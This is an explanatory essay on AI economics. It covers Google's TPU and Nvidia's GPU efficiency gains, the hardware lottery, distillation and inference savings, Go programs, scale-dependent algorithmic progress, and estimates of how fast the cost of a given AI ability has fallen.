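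The decision was easier for Google than it would be for most firms. Speech recognition already worked, so *p* in the funding rule *p* × *s* × *N* > *K* was close to 1, and Google was its own customer, so it would keep the whole saving. Andy Swing, an engineer on the project, told Gartenberg that the team expected to build fewer than 10,000 chips. If the design cost $50 million, that would be more than $5,000 per chip. But the teams behind search, advertising and other services used the chips too, and Google built over 100,000, which would bring the design cost below $500 per chip.

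### A grid of small multipliers

A neuron in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter called a weight and adds up the products. The TPU does this in a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns. A small unit at each of the 65,536 crossings multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total.

Take a neuron with two inputs, 3 and 5, whose weights are 2 and 4. The chip loads the weights into one column before the calculation starts, with the 2 above the 4. In one clock cycle, the upper unit multiplies 3 by 2 and passes the 6 down. In the next cycle, the lower unit multiplies 5 by 4, adds the 6 and gets 26, the neuron's total. Meanwhile the 3 moves right into the next column, where it meets another neuron's weight. Once the grid is full, 256 finished sums come out of the bottom in every cycle. The chip runs at 700 million cycles a second, and each unit does a multiplication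 and an addition in each cycle, so its top speed is

65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

The TPU reads each input once and uses it in up to 256 columns. This saves energy, because reading a number from memory takes much more energy than multiplying it.

Using shorter numbers saves more energy and chip area. Researchers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers, but they can then round each weight to one of the 256 levels that 8 bits can represent, and the network usually still works well. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that an 8-bit multiplication can take as little as a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit multiplication in floating point, the format that lets the decimal point move. An 8-bit addition can take as little as 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area. The TPU also has few of the circuits that help an ordinary processor switch between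 different kinds of work, and its control circuits take up 2% of its area.

### What Google measured

Jouppi and colleagues timed six networks that made up 95% of the TPU's work. They compared the TPU with an Intel server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google was using in its data centres. The table groups the two networks of each type together. Recurrent networks handle sequences, such as sentences, one step at a time, and convolutional networks mostly handle images.

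| Type of network | Share of TPU use, July 2016 | Speed relative to the Intel processor | Speed relative to the K80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered | 61% | 41 and 18.5 times | 16.7 and 60 times |
| Recurrent | 29% | 3.5 and 1.2 times | 8 and 1 times |
| Convolutional | 5% | 40.3 and 71 times | 25.4 and 26.3 times |
| Average, weighted by use | | 29.2 times | 15.3 times |

Google didn't publish what it paid for its chips, so outsiders can't check whether it met the tenfold goal. Jouppi and colleagues compared electricity use instead, because electricity is part of the total cost and tends to rise with the other parts. When the whole server's electricity use is counted, the TPU did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the K80 and 17 to 34 times as much as the Intel processor.

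Much of the K80's disadvantage came from limits on response time. The developers of one network required nearly all answers within 7 milliseconds. A GPU is most efficient when it processes many requests together, but collecting them takes time. Under this limit, the K80 reached 37% of its top speed on the network, while the TPU reached 80% of its own.

The comparison with the Intel processor probably overstates what the new chip contributed, because most of the Intel programs used numbers longer than 8 bits. The TPU did 41 to 83 times as much work per watt as the Intel processor, not counting the host server's power. Google's engineers estimated that the lead would shrink to 12 to 24 times if all six networks used 8-bit arithmetic on the Intel chip. Nvidia had a newer GPU than the K80, but Google ruled it out because its memory lacked the error protection that data centres need.

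T0, a chip from 1995, ran neural networks about 25 times as fast as a standard workstation of the time. Jouppi and colleagues mention in a survey of earlier designs that researchers fitted 25 workstations with the chip and used it for speech recognition. Nobody turned T0 into a product line, and other neural-network chips of the 1990s were short-lived too. Hooker blames the cost of repeatedly redesigning custom chips without a consumer market to pay for it. T0 and the TPU were both meant for speech recognition and gave roughly the same speedup, but by 2013 hundreds of millions of people had phones they could talk to.

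The voice-search projection probably brought Google's chip forward by a year or two. A team at the company was already exploring custom designs, and Google would have run short of computing power anyway once it used neural networks for search and translation. Other engineers were also moving into the field. In 2016, 15% of the papers at ISCA, a leading conference on computer design, were about hardware for neural networks.

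### Matrix units and shorter numbers

Nvidia responded to the same demand by changing its GPUs. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), the slides for a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compares the top speeds of single GPUs when running neural networks. These speeds rose from about 4 trillion operations per second for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100 a decade later. Dally broke this thousandfold gain down as the product of four factors.

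| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 times |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 times |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 times |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 times |

On the K20X, one instruction made a unit do a single multiplication and addition. In Dally's example, fetching and decoding such an instruction takes about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices. A single instruction covers all 64 multiplications needed to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. With the matrix instruction for 8-bit numbers, fetching and decoding takes only 16% as much energy as the arithmetic. The TPU's grid applies the same idea on a larger scale.

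GPUs adopted shorter numbers in several steps. According to a slide by Dally, 16-bit arithmetic arrived with the P100 in 2016 and 8-bit tensor cores with a GPU in 2018. The A100, from 2020, could also skip zeros, but only if at least two of every four neighbouring weights were zero. The H100 then added 8-bit floating point.

Sources disagree about how much the shorter numbers contributed. The Next Platform credits them with a factor of 4 and the design of the chip with a factor of 100, while Dally credits the shorter numbers with a factor of 16. The sources seem to differ mostly in how they count the gain. An 8-bit number is a quarter as long as a 32-bit one, but a multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Its size therefore grows roughly with the square of the length, which gives the factor of 16.

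Going down to 4 bits was harder, because 4 bits can represent only 16 values. The format on Nvidia's recent chips has 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives. If a network has weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 6, the three small weights all become zero in this format. Engineers avoid this by dividing the weights into small groups and giving each group its own multiplier. If the three small weights share a multiplier of 0.01, the chip can store them as 1, 3 and 6 without rounding.

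The Next Platform reports that accuracy drops sharply when engineers simply switch from 8-bit numbers to 4-bit ones. An Nvidia test chip that used better rounding methods did almost 100 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times as many as the H100. Researchers had to find these methods before the shorter numbers were useful, so this part of the gain came from work on algorithms as well as chips.

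By June 2026, Dally put the total gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years, according to a summary of his lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Most of the extra factor of five comes from using 4-bit numbers and putting two large pieces of silicon in one package, each of which doubles the speed. The second piece makes a GPU faster but doesn't make its arithmetic much cheaper, because the buyer pays for both pieces.

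Dally attributes most of the improvement to design and only a factor of 2.5 to manufacturing, which probably understates manufacturing's contribution. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has about 80 billion, so smaller transistors also made room for the matrix units. Much of that shrinkage would have happened without deep learning, because phones and ordinary computers need smaller transistors too.

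The thousandfold gain is also available only to some programs. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 is about 17 times as fast as the K20X and uses three times as much power. The remaining factor of about 60 requires a program that consists mostly of matrix multiplications, still works when the chip rounds its numbers heavily, and can set half its weights to zero. Neural networks usually meet the first two conditions, but many lose accuracy when half their weights are set to zero.

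### Memory and links between chips

Dally's four factors cover only arithmetic, but a chip can do arithmetic only as fast as memory supplies the numbers. Four of Google's six networks ran slowly on the first TPU because it had to wait for their weights to arrive from memory. The designers calculated that memory as fast as the K80's would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

Later chips solved much of this problem by stacking memory chips, running wires vertically through the stack and placing it right beside the processor, where there is room for thousands of connections. The H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes a second, almost 90 times as many as the first TPU. The speed of reading memory still limits how fast a language model can generate text. To produce one token from a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters, an H100 has to read 70 billion bytes, which takes at least 23 milliseconds.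 With 4-bit parameters it takes half as long. Operators also process requests from many users together, so that the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics, first sold stacked memory in a gaming card in 2015, so deep learning didn't produce it. Spending by AI companies has since funded much faster versions.

A model too big for one chip's memory, as GPT-3 was for the A100, has to run on several chips, which exchange results after each layer or two. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting for one another. Google designed its second-generation TPUs for training as well as inference, and joined 256 of them with custom high-speed links. The fourth generation added optical switches, Gartenberg reports. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs. By November 2026 it was shipping at CoreWeave,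 Google Cloud and three other cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Fast links let companies build larger models, but they don't make each calculation much cheaper. In his 2026 lecture, Dally said demand for computing had grown 10-million-fold. If a single GPU became 5,000 times faster, the remaining factor of 2,000 had to come from using more GPUs.

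AI companies now pay for most of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reported that data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue, or 93%, in the three months to October 2026. The rest came from gaming and its other businesses. Nvidia can therefore justify designing each new generation around neural networks, although heavy demand can cause shortages that keep prices up.

### The hardware lottery

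As engineers fit chips more closely to one method, other methods become more expensive by comparison. Hooker says a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning, which lost for decades. By the 1980s, researchers had the standard method for training networks with several layers, and in 1989 Yann LeCun used it to train convolutional networks, the same type as AlexNet. But training deep networks on ordinary processors was impractically slow, and most AI researchers worked on systems of logical rules, which suited the computers and programming languages they had. Hsu points out that neural networks also needed far more data than researchers had before the web, and that ImageNet was finished only in 2009.

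More direct evidence comes from capsule networks, a design for recognising images that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced in 2017. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents an object together with its position and angle, which Hinton hoped would help a network recognise things from unfamiliar viewpoints. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported that capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because their calculations don't fit the large matrix multiplications for which engineers have tuned those chips. This shows that unusual methods are at a disadvantage, but not that capsule networks would otherwise have succeeded, and Hooker doesn't claim that they would have.

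On an H100, a method that can't use short numbers, matrix units or skipped zeros has about a sixtieth of the top speed of a neural network that uses all three. To cost the same to run, it would have to use about a sixtieth as many operations. Its supporters could ask for a chip of their own, but Hooker cites an estimate by Dean that a chip pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years. Few investors would accept that risk for an unproven method, and it is hard to prove a method without suitable hardware.

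Even engineers who designed chips for neural networks tended to choose methods that had already won contests. Jouppi and colleagues complained that all nine papers on such chips at the 2016 ISCA conference dealt with convolutional networks, the type that had made AlexNet famous. Convolutional networks made up about 5% of the work in Google's data centres.

However, specialised chips have outlasted the networks they were designed for. Norman Jouppi, who led the TPU's design, told Gartenberg that his team didn't know what models would look like in two to eight years, only that they would use the same kind of mathematics. For the second TPU, the team gave up the last 10 to 20% of possible optimisation so that the chip wouldn't be obsolete after a year. In June 2017 other Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It soon replaced recurrent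 networks for most language tasks, and it ran well on the GPUs and TPUs that companies already owned.

The transformer is a less convincing counterexample than it seems, because its inventors designed it partly to suit such hardware. A recurrent network has to read a sentence one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words at once during training, using large matrix multiplications. In Google's measurements, recurrent networks had gained the least from the first TPU, and one ran no faster on it than on a GPU. The transformer also gave better translations, so hardware wasn't its only advantage, but an equally accurate network that had to work one word at a time would have cost much more to train.

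The chips therefore suit a range of methods that rely on matrix multiplication, but are much less suited to other methods. Nearly all the expensive AI demonstrations of recent years rely on it, so each improvement in these chips makes those demonstrations cheaper to run, even when nobody designs a chip for them. A demonstration that used a very different method would benefit little, and it would need a customer with as much to save as Google had in 2013 to justify designing a chip for it.

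## How does an expensive model lead to cheap ones?

An expensive model can lower costs even if chips don't improve, because developers can train a small model on its answers. The first reply to SoerenMind relied on this method in 2021, and we now have much better evidence about it.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked at Google, where averaging the predictions of several large networks improved accuracy but could require too much computation for a service with many users.

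A network that labels photographs gives each label a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of label *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the teacher sees a photograph of a dog and scores "dog" 6, "wolf" 3 and "carrot" 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. These numbers contain something that the bare label "dog" does not, namely that a dog looks more like a wolf than like a carrot.

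Training adjusts the student to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = (1 − *w*) × *T*² × (−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ) + *w* × (−log *q*\*)

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature *T*, *q*\* is the student's probability for the correct label at a temperature of 1, and *w* is a small weight. The first term is lowest when the student matches the teacher. The factor *T*² keeps a higher temperature from weakening that term.

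If a student starts with a score of 0 for all three labels and *w* is 0, one training step of size 1 moves each score by *T* × (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ), to 1.00, −0.27 and −0.73. At a temperature of 1, the student then gives "dog" 68%, "wolf" 19% and "carrot" 12%. A step of the same size using only the correct label would have left "wolf" and "carrot" at 21% each.

In a test on handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors, the large network made 67, and a student of the large network made 74. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the ordinary small network had none of the teacher's safeguards against memorising its training examples. Stronger evidence came when Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number in the student, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test,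 though it had learned about them only from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

They also tried the method on a speech model from Android's voice search, the service whose expected growth led Google to build the TPU. One network classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, and ten together reached 61.1%. A single student network trained to imitate the ten reached 60.8%, keeping 86% of the improvement with a tenth of the computation.

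### Copying written reasoning

With language models, developers often skip the probabilities and train the student on the teacher's written answers, as they would on any other text. This works even when they can reach the teacher only through a paid service.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it had trained largely by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then used R1 to produce 800,000 examples and trained six smaller models on them. To test whether a small model could learn to reason without R1's examples, DeepSeek also ran RL directly on a model with 32 billion parameters for more than 10,000 steps.

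| | R1 | 32-billion student of R1 | 32-billion model with its own RL | 1.5-billion student of R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 47.0% | 28.9% | 9.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 55.0% | 33.8% | 49.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 40.2% | 16.9% | 32.9% |

Smaller models gained even less from RL alone. In DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the answers got longer and more repetitive without getting better. RL worked better on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22% on AIME, compared with 8% for a separate version tuned to follow instructions. But a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 55.5%.

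Using the teacher is cheap once it exists. If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they would have cost about $8,800 at the $2.19 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for R1, plus the cost of any answers it threw away. Developers can use fewer examples when the student is large and the task is not too hard. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares R1's students with others trained on about 1,000 examples. At 32 billion parameters, both did equally well on science questions, but on AIME the student trained on fewer examples scored 37% and R1's student scored 83%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap was large even on easier mathematics, at 43% and 82%. A different model wrote the 1,000 examples, so the number of examples may not explain the whole difference.

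A student that trains only on the teacher's finished answers gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself, the teacher computes its own probabilities for every token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A 5,000-token answer therefore gets a correction at every token, whereas RL may give the whole answer a single mark, right or wrong.

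The Chinese technology company Alibaba trained the smaller models in its Qwen3 series first on finished answers and then on-policy, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). In one comparison reported in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and brought the student to 74.4% on AIME, while RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6%. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher, which Alibaba spread over six students. Thinking Machines, an American AI start-up, reports in *On-Policy Distillation* that it matched the result at a fraction of the cost of RL.

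The method sometimes fails. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities the student has not already encountered in training, so a larger model from the same family can be useless as a teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student learning logic puzzles by the standard method collapsed midway through training. With a modified method, a student with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed its 8-billion-parameter teacher, so the teacher's score does not always limit the student's, at least on a narrow task.

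Old models also help make new ones in less direct ways. For Qwen3, Alibaba used its previous generation of models to extract text from documents and to generate textbooks, questions and computer code, which together came to trillions of tokens. The new base models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters performed about as well as older ones roughly twice their size. Alibaba had also doubled the amount of training text, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the text that the older models extracted or generated.

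### Does distillation lose most of the gain?

In 2021, SoerenMind and the first commenter disagreed about this while citing the same Google research on a language model called the Switch Transformer. SoerenMind said that distilling it into a model a fifth of the size lost most of the large model's advantage. The commenter replied that Google could discard 99% of a still larger version and keep nearly a third of the advantage. Both were right, and the distilled model was the same size in both cases. SoerenMind added that these distilled models saved little computation, because a Switch Transformer uses only a small part of its network for each word.

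R1's students allow a similar calculation. The 32-billion-parameter model with its own RL shows roughly what a small model could do without a teacher, and R1 sets the upper limit. In mathematics, the student's share of R1's advantage was

(72.6 − 47.0) ÷ (79.8 − 47.0) = 78%

Distillation kept 66% of the gain in programming and 43% in science. So it now keeps more than it did in 2021, but it can still lose over half of the gain in a subject that needs broad knowledge.

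SoerenMind's point about computation also still applies. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so a student that uses all its 32 billion does nearly as much arithmetic and mainly saves memory. The 14-billion-parameter student was a better trade-off, because it does about 38% as much arithmetic per token as R1 and scored 69.7% in mathematics, 59.1% in science and 53.1% in programming.

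Some reports make distillation sound more impressive by measuring how much of the teacher's total score the student keeps, rather than how much of the teacher's advantage over an ordinary small model. *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025) repeats the well-known result that DistilBERT, a student model, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than its teacher and kept 97% of the teacher's language understanding. Suppose a teacher scores 80, its student 77.6 and an ordinary small model 75. The student has kept 97% of the teacher's score, but only about half of its advantage over the ordinary model.

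Benchmarks may also fail to show what a student model has lost. Epoch AI judges that heavily distilled models are more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, though it gives no measurements. R1's smallest student, for example, scored three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics but well below it in science and programming, so a buyer who looked only at the mathematics score would badly overrate it. If such gaps are common, replacing a large model in practice costs more than the price of the cheapest model that matches its score on a benchmark.

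### Running a model for less

Developers can also use methods that don't need a teacher model to make a large model cheaper to run. High running costs gave them the reason to do so, so these savings are an example of the incentive explanation.

The simplest method is to store the weights in fewer bits, which saves time reading them from memory even if the chip still does its arithmetic at the original precision. In 2022 Elias Frantar and three colleagues compressed a model the size of GPT-3 from 16 bits per weight to 3 or 4, with little loss of accuracy. Their method rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error. At 3 bits, the model fitted on one A100 instead of five and produced each token about 3.25 times as fast. They measured this speedup for a single user, and a service that handles many requests together gains less.

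A mixture-of-experts model, such as R1, uses only part of its network for each token. Many of its layers contain a set of small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The largest Qwen3 model has 128 experts per layer and uses 8, so only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters are active for any one token. Alibaba found that its mixture-of-experts models needed only a fifth as many active parameters to match ordinary models trained on the same data. In 2021 SoerenMind thought that this design mainly made training cheaper, while the commenter thought that it was meant to make models cheaper to use. It makes both cheaper because the model does less arithmetic per token, but the operator still has to keep all of the model's parameters in memory.

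Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. The check takes about as long as generating one token, because the chip reads the large model's weights only once. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, a draft of *k* tokens yields on average

(1 − *a*^(*k* + 1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

tokens per check, including one that the large model supplies itself. With *a* at 80% and four drafted tokens, that is 3.4. If drafting a token takes 5% as long as a check, the whole process is 2.8 times as fast as using the large model alone. Yaniv Leviathan and two colleagues at Google measured gains of two to three times in 2022. Their rule for accepting tokens gives every possible text the same probability as before, so quality doesn't suffer. The large model does extra arithmetic on the drafts it rejects, however, so the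 method helps only while the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory.

The fourth saving is in the memory used for earlier text. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token in every layer. Each layer makes these comparisons in many parallel units called heads. In the original design each head has its own keys and values, but in the largest Qwen3 model the 64 heads in each layer share 4 sets. For a text of 32,768 tokens, this reduces the memory needed from about 101 gigabytes, more than an H100 can hold, to 6.3 gigabytes.

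Joshua Ainslie and colleagues at Google measured the effect of such sharing in 2023. The time per example fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.28, more than a fivefold speedup, while the average score fell from 47.2 to 47.1. They converted an existing model using 5% of its original training compute, so this method also required the expensive model to exist first.

The four gains together should yield less than their product, a factor of over 200, because three of them reduce the time the chip spends waiting for memory. Once that wait is gone, further savings of this kind have no effect.

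### Go programs

The commenter's other example in 2021 was Go. AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 using 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs. The version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 used 48 TPUs. By January 2017 a stronger version was beating top professionals online using 4 TPUs. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, also played on 4 TPUs. It learned entirely from games against itself, and after three days of training it beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0.

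The first version could have been cheaper too. DeepMind also had a version of AlphaGo that ran on a single machine with 8 GPUs, and the large version won 77% of games against it. The small version's rating was close to Fan Hui's. At about $1 an hour for a rented GPU, the large version's GPUs would have cost $176 an hour and the small one's $8. This supports the commenter's claim that master-strength machines were only briefly more expensive than people, and shows how much DeepMind was willing to pay for a modest gain in strength.

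Training remained expensive for longer. DeepMind's main Go run for AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, took about 41 TPU-years. Facebook's imitation, ELF OpenGo, took 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which overtook ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF and KataGo both trained on Nvidia V100s, so newer hardware can't explain the fiftyfold reduction in GPU time.

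One of Wu's improvements was to vary how many positions the program searches before each move. Deep searches produce better moves to learn from, but each game gives only one win or loss, so the program also needs many games. KataGo at first searched 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. This let it play about 2.7 times as many games with the same computation as if it had searched 600 every turn. It learned which moves to choose only from the deep searches.

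Another improvement was to train the program to predict who would own each point on the board at the end, so that a loss gave it feedback on which parts of the board it had misjudged. Wu tested six groups of changes by removing them one at a time. Those that could apply beyond Go sped up training about 3.6 times and those specific to Go about 2.6 times, for a combined speedup of about nine times. Wu suspected that these short tests understated the gains, and attributed some of the remaining difference to engineering.

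KataGo began with random play and did not learn from AlphaGo's moves or anyone else's. Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, used DeepMind's published method but never had its program. KataGo was therefore not trained on the original system's output, as R1's students were on R1's. The case better fits the incentive explanation and the point that engineers learn from a demonstration which approach works. Leela Zero, a volunteer project, did train partly on another program's games, which came from early versions of ELF.

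KataGo's developers later used the efficiency gains to make it stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's newer networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as much as the 2019 run. The paper also describes training an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by luring it into blunders, although human amateurs could beat that opponent. KataGo did not learn from a teacher model, so distillation is not the only cause of brittleness.

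### Gains that appear only at large scale

In Wu's tests, the gains came from many modest improvements. For language models, the largest gains seem to come from very few changes and to depend on how much compute the developer has. The estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months is based on work by Anson Ho and colleagues, who also estimated that training efficiency improved about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where that gain came from.

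Researchers trained small language models, the largest with 29 million parameters, and removed modern improvements from them. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer, produced a gain of only 7.9 times at the smallest scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017, at different amounts of compute. In both, the avoidable part of the prediction error falls as a power of the compute *C*:

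avoidable error = *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

The exponent *a* was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. When a transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much (10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067)) to improve by the same amount. The transformer's lead therefore grows 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute, even without further inventions.

A second change, in how developers split compute between model size and training text, had a similar effect. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. With 100 times the compute, a developer who followed this advice would have made the model 29 times as large and trained it on 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that both should grow about tenfold. The mistake made little difference to small models but more to large ones.

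Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at the compute budgets of 2023. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of training text accounts for a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be just 20-fold.

The exact figures are very uncertain because they extrapolate from small models to budgets about 100,000 times larger. Varying the difference between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. The two changes still account for most of the total, so the finding that gains depend on scale is more certain than the size of the gains.

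Better training text is the main alternative explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and found that the text mattered more. But they tested small models, which would miss most of an advantage that grows with scale, as the transformer's does. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* treats both explanations as plausible, and both could be true.

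It is less clear whether large scale helps people discover better methods or only makes known methods more valuable. The transformer is mostly evidence for the second view. Its inventors didn't need the budgets of 2023 to see that it was better, and even in the smallest tests the modern transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM. Most of its gain came later, as companies trained larger models. Researchers proposed mixture of experts even earlier, in 1991. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts over ordinary models grows with compute. These cases resemble Hanson's example of a method that everyone knows but that is worth using only on a big machine.

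The balance between model size and training text is better evidence that scale leads to discovery. OpenAI's researchers got this balance wrong partly because they drew their conclusions from small models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that other good methods may look mediocre or even harmful in small tests, so a laboratory with little compute would abandon them. Forethought adds that researchers need less skill to recognise a good method in large experiments, because even a badly built transformer would beat a carefully tuned LSTM at today's scale.

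On present evidence, scale has mostly made known methods more valuable, since the transformer's contribution is much larger than the other one. But this evidence omits any method that looked useless in small tests and that nobody tried at large scale, so it probably understates how much scale helps discovery.

In either case, a developer with a small budget gets few of these gains by training its own model from scratch. It can get more through distillation, by using the outputs of a model that somebody else trained at large scale.

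## How fast has the cost of a given AI ability fallen?

If distillation and the other savings work as well in commerce as in the laboratory, buyers should pay less each year for the same ability. Researchers test this by picking a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and tracking the cost of reaching it. They estimate that the cost falls by a factor of about 2 to 900 a year, and the estimates differ mostly because researchers price different things, include different models and track them over different periods.

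### From twofold to 900-fold

In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The fastest fall comes from a very short series of four models. The first, GPT-4o in May 2024, scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and cost $7.50 per million tokens. Seven months later Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, matched that score at 12 cents. The price had fallen about 62-fold, and a line fitted through the four models gives roughly 900-fold when extended to a full year. Without Phi 4, the cheapest model of that quality at the end of 2024 would have been DeepSeek-V3 at 48 cents, and the yearly rate would have been about 80-fold.

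Price series that cover longer periods show slower declines. The price of matching GPT-3's performance on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about tenfold a year.

Prices per token also don't account for answers getting longer. Suppose a new model charges a tenth as much per token as an old one but writes eight times as many tokens to get the same result. Each answer is then only 20% cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

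Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, also measured the cost per question, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it fell 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but 7- to 10-fold on games. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports a faster fall, about 30-fold in the year to August 2026, using costs per task measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

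The lowest estimate is from Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices fell 52% a year, or about twofold. The other researchers mostly tracked the cheapest model at each level of quality, which is better value than most models on sale. Gundlach and colleagues also got lower figures when they included every model. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, dropped from 4.7-fold to 1.6-fold.

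| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman and Bye | A test question, cheapest model that reaches a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
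| CatalystNeuro | A task at a given level of ability | Year to August 2026 | about 30 times |
| Zhu | Tokens from models of all prices, adjusted for quality | 2025 to 2026 | about 2 times |

The price of a given AI ability most plausibly falls 5-fold to 13-fold a year for someone who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Someone who stays with the same model gets almost none of that decline, because the prices of the individual models Zhu tracked fell only about 10% a year.

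### Separating algorithms from chips and margins

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of better algorithms, cheaper chips and smaller profit margins, starting from a regression:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × *t*

The price is the cost of running the benchmark, and *t* is the time in years. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs, and β₂ measures how the price of a fixed score changes over time. The formula spaces high scores further apart, so going from 75% to 90% counts as much as going from 50% to 75%. If β₂ is −1.67, the price falls each year by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3.

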